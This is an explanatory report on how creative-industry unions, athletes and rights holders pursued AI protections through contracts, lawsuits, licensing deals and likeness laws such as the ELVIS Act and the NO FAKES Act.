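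| How should it protect free speech? | Narrow exceptions | Case-by-case balancing | Automatic exemptions for certain works |

Limits on transferring rights matter to players' unions because group licensing depends on thousands of people handing their rights to one seller. The Copyright Office wanted to stop individuals from signing away the rights to their digital replicas outright, a sensible safeguard for a young singer negotiating with a record company. Unions could probably work with licences instead, but a law with short time limits or strict consent rules might force them to renew their permissions constantly.

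Game companies are also the unions' customers, so the dispute over definitions is partly about price. *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, uses Madden NFL as an example of a game that depends on digital replicas. *The NO FAKES Act and the Video Game Industry*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, warns developers that the bill's definition could cover photorealistic athletes in sports games. A publisher with a group licence already has permission for those athletes, so a wider right would mainly strengthen the union's bargaining position when the contract comes up for renewal.

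McDonald did not mention the coalition or the copying of photographs, articles or broadcasts for AI training. His testimony therefore supports the coalition's demand about voices and likenesses but not its demand about copyrighted works.

### Wayne Gretzky's fake interview

Deepfakes bring athletes and copyright owners closer together. Jonathan Seiden, a lawyer at the sports and entertainment company Endeavor, told the same hearing that a deepfake had shown the retired hockey star Wayne Gretzky endorsing a sham AI investment service in an interview.

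Endeavor asked websites to take the video down. Many social media sites, and the company that had registered the scammers' domain name, refused unless Endeavor could prove who owned the copyright in the underlying footage. It took weeks to find the original video and get the owner's chief lawyer to complain, and the fake disappeared only after that.

American law gives websites a strong reason to act on copyright complaints, since prompt removal protects them from liability for what their users post. In 2024, no general federal procedure gave them a similar reason to act on complaints about likenesses, so Gretzky had to rely on someone else's copyright to stop an impersonation of him.

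An athlete in that position would benefit from allies among copyright owners and would also want a federal right of his own. The coalition offers both. But Gretzky's agents handled the matter, not the hockey players' union, so the story shows a possible motive for the union to join but doesn't prove that the union had it.

### Ties to the rest of the labour movement

The AFL-CIO, a union federation and founding member of the coalition, had been recruiting athletes. In June 2022 its president, Liz Shuler, announced a Sports Council to bring players' unions together, according to IAM District 70's *Service + Solidarity Spotlight*. The football players' union and several soccer unions were among the council's founders.

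The baseball players joined the federation and the council that September. PBS News' *Major League Baseball Players Association joins the AFL-CIO* quoted IATSE, the stage and film crews' union, welcoming them. IATSE members also work on baseball broadcasts. According to the Union Label and Service Trades Department, the women's basketball and men's soccer players followed in February 2023, weeks before the coalition launched.

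It would be natural to conclude that the AFL-CIO brought the players' unions into the coalition. The membership records only partly support this:

| Players' union | In the AFL-CIO in March 2023? | Founding member of the coalition? |
|---|---|---|
| NFL | Yes | Yes |
| Major League Baseball | Yes | Yes |
| NHL | No | Yes |
| WNBA (women's basketball) | Yes | No |
| Major League Soccer | Yes | No |
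| National Women's Soccer League | Yes | No |
| NBA (men's basketball) | No | No |

The hockey union is the clearest exception. Bloomberg Government's *Soccer Association Joins AFL-CIO, Adding to Sports Union Roster* did not include it in a list of the council's members in late February 2023. Associated Press' *NHL Players’ Association to join AFL-CIO* (2025) dates the union's affiliation to February 2025, nearly two years after it signed the coalition's principles.

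Several unions in the AFL-CIO did not sign, perhaps because they felt that the federation's own signature covered them. The federation may still have invited the football and baseball unions, but a union did not have to be a member to sign.

Players' unions have supported writers and journalists, though the best evidence comes from after the campaign's launch. In May 2023, eight of them backed the Writers Guild of America's strike in a joint statement, which NBPA's *Professional Sports Unions Support the Writers Guild of America* (2023) reproduces.

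That summer the guild held a "Sports Solidarity Day" on its picket line outside a CBS building in Manhattan. Front Office Sports' *Union Leaders for MLB, NFL, NHL Support Writer’s Strike* reported speeches by leaders of the coalition's three founding players' unions: Lloyd Howell (football), Bruce Meyer (baseball) and Marty Walsh (hockey).

Meyer compared the studios to the 30 team owners he bargains against and told the writers that their strength lay in refusing to work. Howell mentioned that some former NFL players belong to the Writers Guild or the actors' union. Retired athletes who become actors or commentators can care about scripts, voices and likenesses.

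Nothing in the speeches, as Front Office Sports reported them, concerned AI. The speakers talked about wages, solidarity and stubborn employers.

Journalists received similar help in March 2024, when the AFL-CIO and players' unions from at least seven leagues called for fair treatment of *Sports Illustrated* staff, according to Front Office Sports' *NFL, MLB, NHL Unions Come to Defense of ‘Sports Illustrated’ Guild* and WFTV. The Arena Group, which published the magazine under licence, had missed a $3.75 million payment to the magazine's owner, lost the licence and laid off staff. Unionised employees feared that Arena would make a new deal to keep publishing the magazine, then replace them with non-union workers.

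The outlet called this a rare sign of solidarity, given the uneasy relationship between players and the press. According to BroBible's *7 Major Sports’ Players’ Associations Threaten ‘Sports Illustrated’ Over Union Busting*, the NewsGuild of New York supported the magazine's staff union. The NewsGuild had by then been in the coalition for almost a year. The hockey players signed this statement too, though they still did not belong to the federation.

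The players' unions thus had working relationships with other unions that did not depend on formal membership. Such ties make it easier to reach a union and get it to sign a list of principles, but they don't explain why a players' union would care about AI.

### The missing basketball players

The National Basketball Players Association (NBPA), which represents some of the world's most recognisable athletes, was not a founder of the Human Artistry Campaign. It was not listed as a member on the campaign's website in November 2024.

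The NBPA may not have been asked to join because it was outside the AFL-CIO. But the hockey union was also outside the AFL-CIO, and it joined. The NBPA had also acted alongside other unions, signing the 2023 statement in support of the writers.

A lack of interest in likeness rights is an even less convincing explanation, because the NBPA had its own licensing company, Think450. Marketing Dive reported in June 2026 that the union had replaced it with Plyrs Untd, a consumer brand that manages name, image and likeness rights for NBA players.

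The NBPA's absence slightly weakens the financial explanation, because it had much the same property at stake as the unions that joined. It may have preferred to act alone or never got round to signing, but no public statement confirms either reason.

### What the coalition gained from athletes

The coalition had its own reasons to want players' unions. Record companies asking Congress for stronger rights are easy to portray as businesses protecting their profits. A quarterback whose face appears in a fake advertisement is a more sympathetic witness, and legislators can understand his complaint without knowing copyright law. Athletes also appeal to voters in places where the entertainment industry employs few people, such as the football cities of Green Bay and Buffalo.

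Two details of the launch fit this inference. The RIAA release included "athletes" in its headline description of the members, although only three of the 45 organisations came from sport. The heading of principle 3 refers only to "professional performers", and athletes appear in the final sentence. The drafters may have added them late to bring the players' unions in, though no drafting history is public.

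A separate fight over college sport offers better evidence of athletes' political value. Players' unions have opposed the SCORE Act, a bill that would set national rules for college athletics. Six of them, including the NBPA, held an online press conference with Senator Maria Cantwell and former athletes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Former College, Pro Players Warn SCORE Act Will Hurt College Sports’ Most*. Speakers warned that the bill would roll back athletes' rights over their names and images. The unions could offer a senator recognisable people with first-hand experience, which few trade associations can do.

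The unions could have been equally useful to the coalition, but their work on college sport served their own current and future members. That work doesn't show that they spent as much time on AI.

Players also have a weaker interest in the coalition's copyright demands, because others usually own the game footage and, as with the trading card, the photographs. If AI companies had to pay to train on that material, players would get a share only if their contracts provided for one.

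Most athletes worry mainly about what AI models produce, but they also have some stake in how the models are trained. Seiden told the USPTO hearing that Endeavor's clients feared business partners would use existing performances or images to train AI tools and then generate more content without paying them. The coalition's demand for complete records of likenesses in training data would help clients prove such use. A growing number of players also produce podcasts and other programmes, and may own the copyrights.

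The unions support a federal likeness law only if it avoids broad preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. McDonald told the USPTO hearing that overriding stronger state protections would "invite chaos", because existing contracts rely on those protections. He wanted federal law to set a minimum, as it does for wages.

The unions have also opposed federal limits on state laws in college sport. The AFL-CIO wrote a letter against the SCORE Act on behalf of its Sports Council, saying that Congress should not prevent states from protecting student athletes. The Stand (2026) reported that in June 2026 the federation objected to a college sports bill that would block state laws on fair pay for names, images and likenesses. Front Office Sports listed the football, baseball and hockey players' unions among the signatories.

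Technology companies, by contrast, want a federal replica law to override state laws. J. Scott Evans of Adobe, which makes image-editing software, told the USPTO hearing that this preemption was the most important feature of such a law, because companies should not have to follow 51 different sets of rules. The players' unions would have good reason to object if the coalition gave up state protections to win these companies' support.

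## What the members did separately: strikes, lawsuits and licences

The coalition's members acted separately to win most of the money and enforceable rules they got from companies before January 2026. The unions worked through employment contracts, while authors and record labels went to court.

### The screenwriters' contract

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023, when their contract with the studios ran out. The studios at first offered only annual meetings about technology, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. Nearly five months into the strike, they accepted rules on AI. The screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild, backed the January 2026 campaign but may never have joined the coalition.

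The most important rule is that AI is not a writer and text it generates is not "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and other work that writers sell. Without this rule, a studio could generate a bad screenplay, hand it to a writer and pay only the rewrite fee, which is lower than the fee for writing a script. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that under the contract the studio must treat that person as the first writer. The AI draft also can't disqualify the writer from a credit or "separated rights", which cover other uses of the story, such as a book or a stage play.

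Studios must tell writers when material they hand over contains AI text, and they can't require anyone to use a program like ChatGPT. A writer may use one if the company agrees. The Authors Guild notes that the company can refuse a use that might endanger its copyright in the script, a real risk under the Copyright Office's policy on machine-made work.

These rules remove much of the financial reason for generating scripts with AI, but they don't forbid it. Written By, the magazine of the guild's western branch, reported that the guild had met with every major studio to ask about its plans and had seen no evidence of AI-written scripts. That is mildly reassuring, because the guild would hear quickly from members if studios were handing them AI drafts. For anything else, the guild depends largely on what the companies choose to disclose in confidential meetings.

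The contract leaves the question of AI training open. It describes the law as "uncertain and rapidly developing" and reserves everyone's rights, so the guild can still argue that training on members' scripts breaks the contract or the law, and the studios can still disagree.

Since the studios own the scripts, the guild has had to ask them to defend the copyrights. On 11 December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to "come off the sidelines" and act against AI developers. Six months later, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an image-generation company. The studios had their own reasons to sue, since Midjourney's users could make pictures of their characters, and nothing public connects the suit to the letter. The 2023 AI terms don't guarantee writers a share of any damages the studios may win.

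The guild also advises writers to refuse AI transcription when they pitch ideas over Zoom, because the transcript would give the company a written treatment for free.

### Actors and their digital replicas

The actors' strike began in July 2023 and lasted 118 days. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose, including AI training. The studios disputed that account at the time. SAG-AFTRA members approved the final agreement in December 2023, with 78% in favour.

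The agreement requires an actor's consent before a producer makes a digital replica, and again before the producer uses it in scenes the actor never performed. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* sets out the conditions. The producer must describe the intended use in "reasonably specific" terms, and the actor must sign or initial that clause separately. Each consent covers one project, except for named series such as a trilogy. If an actor has died without consenting, the producer must ask the estate or the union.

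Pay depends on how the producer made the replica and where it appears:

| What appears on screen | What the producer owes |
|---|---|
| Replica of a principal actor, in the film for which it was made | Pay for the days the actor would have worked, plus residuals |
| The same replica in another film | A negotiated fee, no lower than the daily minimum |
| Replica made without the actor's participation | A negotiated fee with no minimum |
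| Replica of a background actor, in the film for which it was made | Nothing extra, unless the replica plays a principal role |
| Synthetic performer who resembles no recognisable actor | Whatever the union can negotiate |

If an actor films for four days and the studio then uses a replica in scenes that would have taken two more, the studio owes two extra days' pay at the actor's usual rate. But if the original fee would have covered those days, the actor gets nothing more. The union's example of this exception is a major performer on an hour-long television show who works three days in person and whose replica is used for another three. Actors on large flat fees generally get no extra pay either.

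Some SAG-AFTRA members thought the consent rules were much too weak. Shaan Sharma, who voted against the deal on the union's national board, feared that studios would refuse to hire anyone who wouldn't agree to a replica. In the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023), Sharma called consent at the time of employment "coercion".

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) later confirmed that a producer could turn down an actor for refusing to be scanned: "The short answer is yes." It added that producers had made scanning a condition of employment before the contract, though less openly, and that actors would now at least know in advance.

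Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that a longer strike would not have given the union more leverage and that no strike could have stopped AI. He may well have been right, and rejecting the deal would have left actors with the old practice and none of the new pay. But Sharma's objection still holds for most members, because an actor hired for a day usually can't refuse a scan and keep the part, as a star can. The consent that the coalition demands in its third principle is therefore worth far more to famous performers than to obscure ones.

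Synthetic performers, which are computer-generated characters that look human but resemble no recognisable actor, caused a separate argument. A company can make them with a model trained on footage of thousands of real actors. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised the union on AI, attacked the union for accepting them at all, according to Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023).

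SAG-AFTRA's contract gives the union notice and a chance to bargain when a producer plans to use a synthetic performer. An individual actor has a claim only if the producer put the actor's name and a facial feature into the prompt and the result has a recognisable eye, nose, ear or mouth. An actor whose films were only part of the training data has no such claim. The union's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) reported no widespread plans to use synthetic performers, and the union had not yet decided what it would ask for. The union returned to the subject in its 2026 contract, which TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* describes.

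### The video game strike

Video game performers work under a different contract, and SAG-AFTRA called them out on strike in July 2024. The struck companies included Activision, Electronic Arts and Insomniac Games, according to Windows Central's *SAG-AFTRA video game actors approve new agreement* (2025). Two of these had ties to other coalition members. Electronic Arts was a major customer of the football players' union, and Insomniac belonged to Sony, whose record company is a member of the RIAA.

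Game actors were particularly exposed to AI. Much of their work is recording dialogue, often thousands of short lines, and a voice model can produce more without another session. A game can also generate speech during play, so nobody knows beforehand what the character will say.

In July 2025, SAG-AFTRA members approved a new agreement with 95.04% of the vote (GamesBeat, *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*, 2025). Minimum pay rose by 15.17% immediately, with three further rises of 3% bringing the total increase to about 26% by November 2027.

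Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* summarises the agreement's full text, which requires employers to pay by the line for dialogue generated with a replica of a performer's voice. A line is roughly ten words, so a studio that adds 300 words to a character after the actor has finished recording owes payment for about 30 lines.

Employers have to say whether they will use a performer's voice for real-time generation and whether the replica will use profanity or racial slurs. For most uses, they can't collect consent for future games when they first hire a performer. Performers can suspend their consent to new generated material during a strike, so a company can't use their replicas to keep production going.

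Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used replicas and how it calculated the pay. Voice actors could hardly find this out themselves, because a large game has too many branches to play through and count the synthetic lines.

The agreement doesn't cover ordinary animation software, noise reduction or pitch adjustment. It runs until October 2028, a long time for rules about this technology.

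### AI clauses in newsrooms

The NewsGuild bargains with one publisher at a time rather than negotiating a single contract like Hollywood's, so its members' protection depends on where they work.

An early success came at Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, PC Mag and Lifehacker. The union there, which represented about 60 people, had authorised a walkout on Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. The three sites produce roughly 100 shopping articles for the event and earn commissions from them. The company settled in July 2024. According to Nieman Lab (2024), the tentative contract barred it from laying off union members or cutting their base salaries because of generative AI, the first such guarantee in a NewsGuild contract.

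Ziff Davis could still use AI to write articles if human editors directed and reviewed the work and the site labelled it. It could not use AI to impersonate an employee without consent. This precaution was sensible because the new owners of a defunct technology blog had just begun publishing AI-generated articles under the names of its former writers.

Other newsrooms got less. FT Specialist, a division of the Financial Times, agreed in 2023 to discuss new technology with the union in advance and to bargain over its effects. MinnPost, a nonprofit news site in Minnesota, promised that a person would edit and fact-check all AI-generated content. Jon Schleuss, the guild's president, wrote in NewsGuild's *In France, AI profits go to reporters* that the union had AI terms in 43 contracts by September 2025.

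Politico tested one of these clauses. Its contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially change people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. It also required human oversight and compliance with Politico's ethical standards whenever the company used AI in newsgathering.

During the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, Politico ran AI-generated "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage. No editor had checked them, and Politico left factual errors uncorrected. A second tool produced 500-word reports for paying subscribers, citing reporters' articles, and editors did not review those either. The union filed grievances in August 2024 and then went to arbitration, a private hearing whose outcome normally binds both sides.

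On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract's terms on notice, bargaining and human oversight. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) quotes his view that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down both tools, according to the NewsGuild.

The arbitrator enforced a promise Politico had made, so the ruling gives no rights to journalists whose employers made no such promise. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*.

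The guild announced the ruling on 1 December 2025, the same day it launched a national campaign called "News, Not Slop" ("slop" is slang for low-quality AI content). NewsGuild's *Standing Up to Protect Journalism from AI Slop* (2025) lists a petition, a town hall, leafleting outside a Reuters conference and a rally at Business Insider's offices. These actions targeted news publishers. Seven weeks later, the January 2026 campaign, whose backers included news publishers, directed its complaints at technology companies.

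### Authors in court

Most authors are self-employed, so they have no employer to strike against. In the United States they generally can't bargain collectively, because antitrust law treats them as independent businesses. But they often own their copyrights, so they can sue for infringement.

In September 2023 the Authors Guild, a founding member of the coalition, sued OpenAI in New York together with 17 writers, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin. They alleged that OpenAI had trained its models on copies of their novels without permission, probably taken from pirate websites, and that ChatGPT could produce summaries and unauthorised sequels. The court later combined the case with others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the authors pursue their claim over ChatGPT's outputs, citing its summaries of Martin's fantasy series. He had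 not ruled on fair use when the January 2026 campaign began.

A case that the guild did not bring produced money first. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, in California in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup divided Anthropic's conduct into three parts:

- **Training on the authors' books was lawful.** Alsup called it highly transformative fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work.
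- **Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was lawful.** The company had cut up millions of printed books, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. Each scan replaced a copy that it had paid for.
- **Building a permanent library from pirated books was unlawful.** Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites and meant to keep them whether or not it ever trained on them.

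The third finding exposed the company to large damages. Under American law, the owner of a copyright registered in time can claim statutory damages, a sum set within legal limits, without proving financial loss. The usual minimum is $750 per work and the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000, so damages for 500,000 books could range from $375 million to $75 billion.

Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion. IPWatchdog reports that the settlement covers an estimated 500,000 books, which works out to about $3,000 each, and calls it the largest copyright recovery on record. Authors may receive less than $3,000 per book, because lawyers' fees come out of the fund first and authors commonly have to split the rest with their publishers.

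Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained the books, so the sum is not the price of a training licence. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer could buy one second-hand copy of each book, scan it and train on it without paying the author. The settlement released Anthropic only from past claims, gave it no licence for future training and set no precedent.

Several members of the coalition objected to this reasoning. In November 2025 the AI Coalition for Data Integrity, a separate group supported by music organisations, the writers' guilds and SAG-AFTRA, filed a brief in the Thomson Reuters appeal. According to Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case*, the brief argued that Alsup and the judge in the authors' similar case against Meta had wrongly treated AI training as automatically transformative and had not properly considered market harm.

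### The photographers' paperwork

The Bartz settlement covered only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time. Unlike publishers, photographers usually don't register their work in time, which helps explain why their societies have put so much effort into registration rules. Neither the American Society of Media Photographers (ASMP) nor Professional Photographers of America appears to have brought an AI lawsuit of its own.

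In September 2023 ASMP surveyed its 6,500 members about AI. ASMP and NANPA, an association of nature photographers, included the early results in their filing to the Copyright Office, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). Of the 156 people who replied, four had signed a paid contract letting an AI company use their pictures. Only 3.2% had found their own work in a training set.

One photographer found several of his pictures in LAION-5B by searching for his name, then began searching for the rest one image at a time. Others had hundreds of thousands of images to check. Another member's studio had lost a $100,000 project to AI. About one in six respondents had used generative AI, mostly to retouch pictures.

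Only about 2% of the photographers contacted responded, so the survey can't establish how common any of this was. Those who were angry about AI were probably more likely to answer. But even in this group only four people had licences, so such contracts were probably rare in 2023.

A photographer who finds a stolen picture can't sue in federal court until the image is registered. HHR Art Law's *Easy Does It* (2026) describes the present system, under which one application covers up to 750 photographs and costs $55. All the published pictures in a group must date from the same calendar year. A photographer with an archive of 100,000 images would need at least 134 applications, or $7,370 in fees, and would also have to spend hours sorting files by date.

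In December 2025 Senators Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Visual Artists Copyright Reform Act, which both photographers' societies endorsed. It would raise the limit to 3,000 photographs and remove the calendar-year rule. The same archive would then need 34 applications, costing $1,870 at the current fee. Artists could also buy an annual subscription for unlimited registrations, or pay half the usual fee and postpone the Copyright Office's examination until they needed it. The bill would also add a searchable registry of photographs and their owners, according to *Welch, Blackburn Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Empower Visual Artists* (2025), from Welch's office.

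The registry could be as useful as the lower fees. AI developers often argue that they can't find the owners of billions of pictures, and a public database would weaken that argument. But the bill would do little about pictures that developers have already copied, because statutory damages usually require registration before the infringement. In January 2026 the bill had no visible support beyond its two sponsors.

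Photographers can also take disputes worth up to $30,000 to the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal. It is cheaper than a federal court, but a defendant may refuse to take part, and an AI company that can afford expensive lawyers has good reason to refuse.

### The record labels, Suno and Udio

The major labels had the copyright registrations and the money to sue. In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York. Both companies run services that turn a short written description into a finished song with vocals. By then, little more than a year after the coalition's launch, amateurs could make passable pop songs in less than a minute.

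The labels concentrated on copying during training because copyright in a sound recording covers the actual recorded sounds, and American law allows anyone to imitate them. If Suno produced a new track that sounded like a famous singer but reused no part of her recording, the label would have no claim over the track as a recording. (The songwriter might, if the tune was too similar, and the singer might if the voice was recognisably hers.) The labels therefore needed to show that the services had copied their recordings to build the models. As evidence, they typed in detailed descriptions of well-known songs and got back close imitations of "Johnny B. Goode" and other hits.

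Suno told the court it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, which would include the labels' catalogues, and argued this was fair use.

No judge had decided that question when the settlements started. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service for 2026. Udio immediately stopped letting users download the songs they made, which angered many of them. Warner settled with both Udio and Suno in November. Suno promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads to paying customers. Universal and Sony continued their lawsuits against Suno.

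The labels' settlements included licences for future use and some control over the product, neither of which the authors had got from Anthropic. The limit on downloads may be worth as much to a label as the fee, since songs that stay inside Udio can't compete with the label's artists on Spotify. In their brief in the Thomson Reuters appeal, the RIAA and the music publishers' association cited numerous music licences like these as evidence of a market that unlicensed training would damage.

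### Who gets the licence money, and who may say yes

Once AI companies began to pay, the coalition's members had to face the question of what should happen to the money, which its seven principles don't address. Complete Music Update wrote in January 2026 that rights holders and creators were "more or less aligned" against unlicensed training, but not necessarily on this question. Musicians' groups in several countries were criticising the major labels for secrecy about the Udio and Suno deals. Irving Azoff, who manages the Eagles and founded a lobby group for recording artists, warned after the first settlement that artists could end up with scraps.

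The labels have responded mostly by addressing consent. Universal and Warner said artists could choose whether to take part, and Warner promised them control over how their names, voices and likenesses were used. This is a substantial concession, because a label that owns a recording can often license it without asking the singer.

Neither company has published its fees or the formula for dividing them, so musicians have to decide whether to opt in without knowing what they will earn. A label has a commercial reason to keep its prices private, since the next AI company would treat a published price as the starting point for negotiations. But it could give the figures to artists' auditors in confidence.

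Having a choice also helps some musicians less than others. A famous singer can damage the service by withholding her voice. A session drummer who played on 500 recordings usually owns none of them, and nobody will type his name into a prompt. He is in a similar position to the actor whose old films helped train a synthetic performer.

SAG-AFTRA's 2024 contract with the major record companies reserves the words "artist" and "singer" for humans, and requires consent and a minimum payment before a label releases a recording that uses a digital replica of an artist's voice. Like the film contract, it deals mainly with replicas, though licences for AI training may be worth more.

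Journalists have the same complaint about their publishers. The News/Media Alliance told the Thomson Reuters court that publishers had signed more than 100 licences with AI companies. Two months earlier, Schleuss had told Nieman Lab that publishers refused to give the union "basic details" of such deals when it asked for a share. The two statements are compatible, because a trade association can describe the market in general terms without revealing any member's contract. But reporters can reasonably ask why publishers consider the licences too confidential to discuss with the people who wrote the articles when their trade association cites them in court.

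French unions have done better. The NewsGuild reports that staff at Le Monde receive 25% of the revenue from AI licences. French law helps them because it entitles press publishers to payment from technology companies, and journalists to part of that payment. American journalists have to bargain for a share. The guild has also tried to get a share written into law, and supported a bill on payments from technology platforms to publishers only when the bill directed 70% of the money to journalists.

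A member of the New York Times union's bargaining committee described how the company pays reporters for licensed work in NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, an interview conducted during contract talks in 2026. A reporter whose article is licensed to a Brazilian newspaper gets a percentage, the member said, but gets nothing if the company licenses its whole archive for AI training.

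One ASMP member supplied pictures to Getty Images, which built an image generator with the chip company NVIDIA. Getty relied on a contractual right to "create derivatives", so it did not need to ask his permission again. He told ASMP that he expected to be paid through "an opaque formula".

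## What the coalition did together in Washington and the states, 2023 to 2025

These agreements bound only the companies that signed them, so they could not stop a stranger from cloning a singer's voice at home. The coalition's members needed new laws to prevent that, and they got the first one in Tennessee.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee Governor Bill Lee signed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act at a Nashville honky-tonk on 21 March 2024, ten weeks after its introduction. The House had passed it 93 to 0 and the Senate 30 to 0, according to RIAA's *ELVIS Act Becomes Law as Tennessee Leads the Nation* (2024).

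Tennessee's 1984 right-of-publicity law covered a person's name, photograph and likeness, mainly in advertising and merchandise. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) adds the voice, including any simulation that listeners can readily identify. It covers such an AI imitation even if it contains no recording of the real singer.

The Act also goes beyond advertising. Anyone who releases a person's voice or likeness to the public, knowing the person hasn't authorised it, can be sued. So can anyone who knowingly distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or image without permission. That would cover a program built to sound like one country star, but probably not a general image generator. Breaking these rules is also a misdemeanour (Holland & Knight, 2024).

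Record companies gained their own right to sue over a fake of a singer's voice if they have an exclusive recording contract with the singer. Copyright gives labels no such claim over an imitation, which helps explain why the RIAA, whose members mostly own copyrights, worked so hard for a law about voices.

The Act exempts news, satire, commentary and some portrayals of real people, but only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". The Constitution already protects those uses, so the exemptions add little certainty for a filmmaker or comedian.

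Individual members did most of the lobbying. Four of them (the RIAA, SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Nashville Songwriters Association) organised a day of meetings with legislators at the state capitol, according to Gospel Music Association's *Natalie Grant and Matt Maher Address Tennessee House of Representatives*. Jessie Richard, the RIAA's senior vice president of public policy, spoke at a February hearing with the actor Chrissy Metz and the songwriter Jamie Moore, as Nashville Songwriters Association International's *Landmark ELVIS Act Builds Momentum in Tennessee House* (2024) reported. The coalition contributed publicity photographs and statements from its senior adviser, Moiya McTier.

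The Office of the Tennessee Governor's *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law* (2024) lists 20 supporting organisations besides the RIAA. Nearly all are from music, and none represents athletes or photographers, although the law protects a person's image as well as their voice. Music supports more than 61,000 jobs in Tennessee, according to the same page, so few other states would have been as easy to persuade.

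### From the No AI FRAUD Act to the NO FAKES Act

The coalition was already asking Congress for a national version of the ELVIS Act. On 10 January 2024, the day Lee unveiled that act, Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, introduced the No AI FRAUD Act with three colleagues. BroadwayWorld published the coalition's endorsement the same day in *Human Artistry Campaign Endorses Landmark No AI Fraud Act* (2024).

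Three weeks later the coalition bought an advertisement in USA Today. Bootleg Betty's *Bette Midler & 300 Artists Support Bill Regulating AI Voice Cloning* (2024), a post on a Bette Midler fan site, lists some of the nearly 300 names on it, including Cardi B, Bradley Cooper and the estate of Johnny Cash. The Recording Academy helped collect the names.

The campaign's argument extended beyond celebrities. The Trichordist's *In the fight for AI Justice* reproduced material that mentioned sexual deepfakes of high school girls in New Jersey as well as a fake dental advertisement featuring Tom Hanks. This broader argument made the bill easier to support for members of Congress with no entertainment industry in their districts.

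The No AI FRAUD Act reportedly drew on the NO FAKES Act, a Senate discussion draft from October 2023 that became the coalition's main federal bill. Senators formally introduced the NO FAKES Act in July 2024, again with the coalition's endorsement, according to the Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Introduced in the Senate*. They reintroduced a revised version on 9 April 2025.

### How the 2025 NO FAKES text would work

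The bill covers only "highly realistic" computer-generated voices and images that people can readily identify as a particular individual. A cartoon of a quarterback would probably fall outside it, as would authorised sampling, remixing and remastering.

The U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2025* would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their own voice and appearance. Living people could license this right but not sell it outright. After a person's death, their heirs would hold it for ten years. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they had been making active public use of the person's voice or likeness.

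A licence from a living adult could last no more than ten years, and would have to be in writing, signed, and reasonably specific about the intended uses. For a child, the limit would be five years or the child's eighteenth birthday, whichever came first, and a court would have to approve the licence. A film or song made under a valid licence could stay in circulation after the licence ended.

These limits don't apply to a licence governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas, as SAG-AFTRA's film contract already does. The players' unions would benefit from this exemption only if such an agreement also governed their group licences. Otherwise, the ten-year limit would matter little to them, since most football careers are shorter. But the required description of uses could be awkward, because a group licence covers products that nobody has designed yet.

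The bill would hold liable anyone who publishes an unauthorised replica or distributes a tool for making one. A tool counts if its makers designed it primarily to replicate specific people without permission, if they market it for that purpose, or if it has little other commercial use. Makers of general-purpose tools are otherwise protected, even when a customer misuses the product.

In the earlier example, a shop used an image model to put a quarterback in a sports drink advertisement. The quarterback could sue the shop if it knew he hadn't agreed. He couldn't sue the developer of a general image model, but he could sue someone who knowingly sold an app advertised for making fake pictures of him. A label may sue over fakes of its recording artists, as in Tennessee. A players' union has no such automatic right, though it might qualify through a licence from the player.

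**What platforms must do.** A website that hosts other people's uploads would be liable only after it had received a proper notice or a court order, or had deliberately avoided one. The procedure has five steps:

1. The person depicted, or a representative, sends a written notice to the website's registered agent and identifies the fake.
2. The website removes it as soon as is technically and practically feasible.
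3. A site that mainly hosts user uploads also removes later copies that match the fake's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file.
4. The website tells both the complainant and the uploader.
5. If the uploader sues the complainant over a false notice within 14 days, the website may put the material back.

Under this procedure, Wayne Gretzky's agents could have complained about his fake interview themselves, without first spending weeks finding the owner of the footage. The fingerprint rule may be weaker than it sounds because the website chooses the fingerprinting method. One permitted method, a cryptographic hash, gives a completely different result if somebody trims a second from a video.

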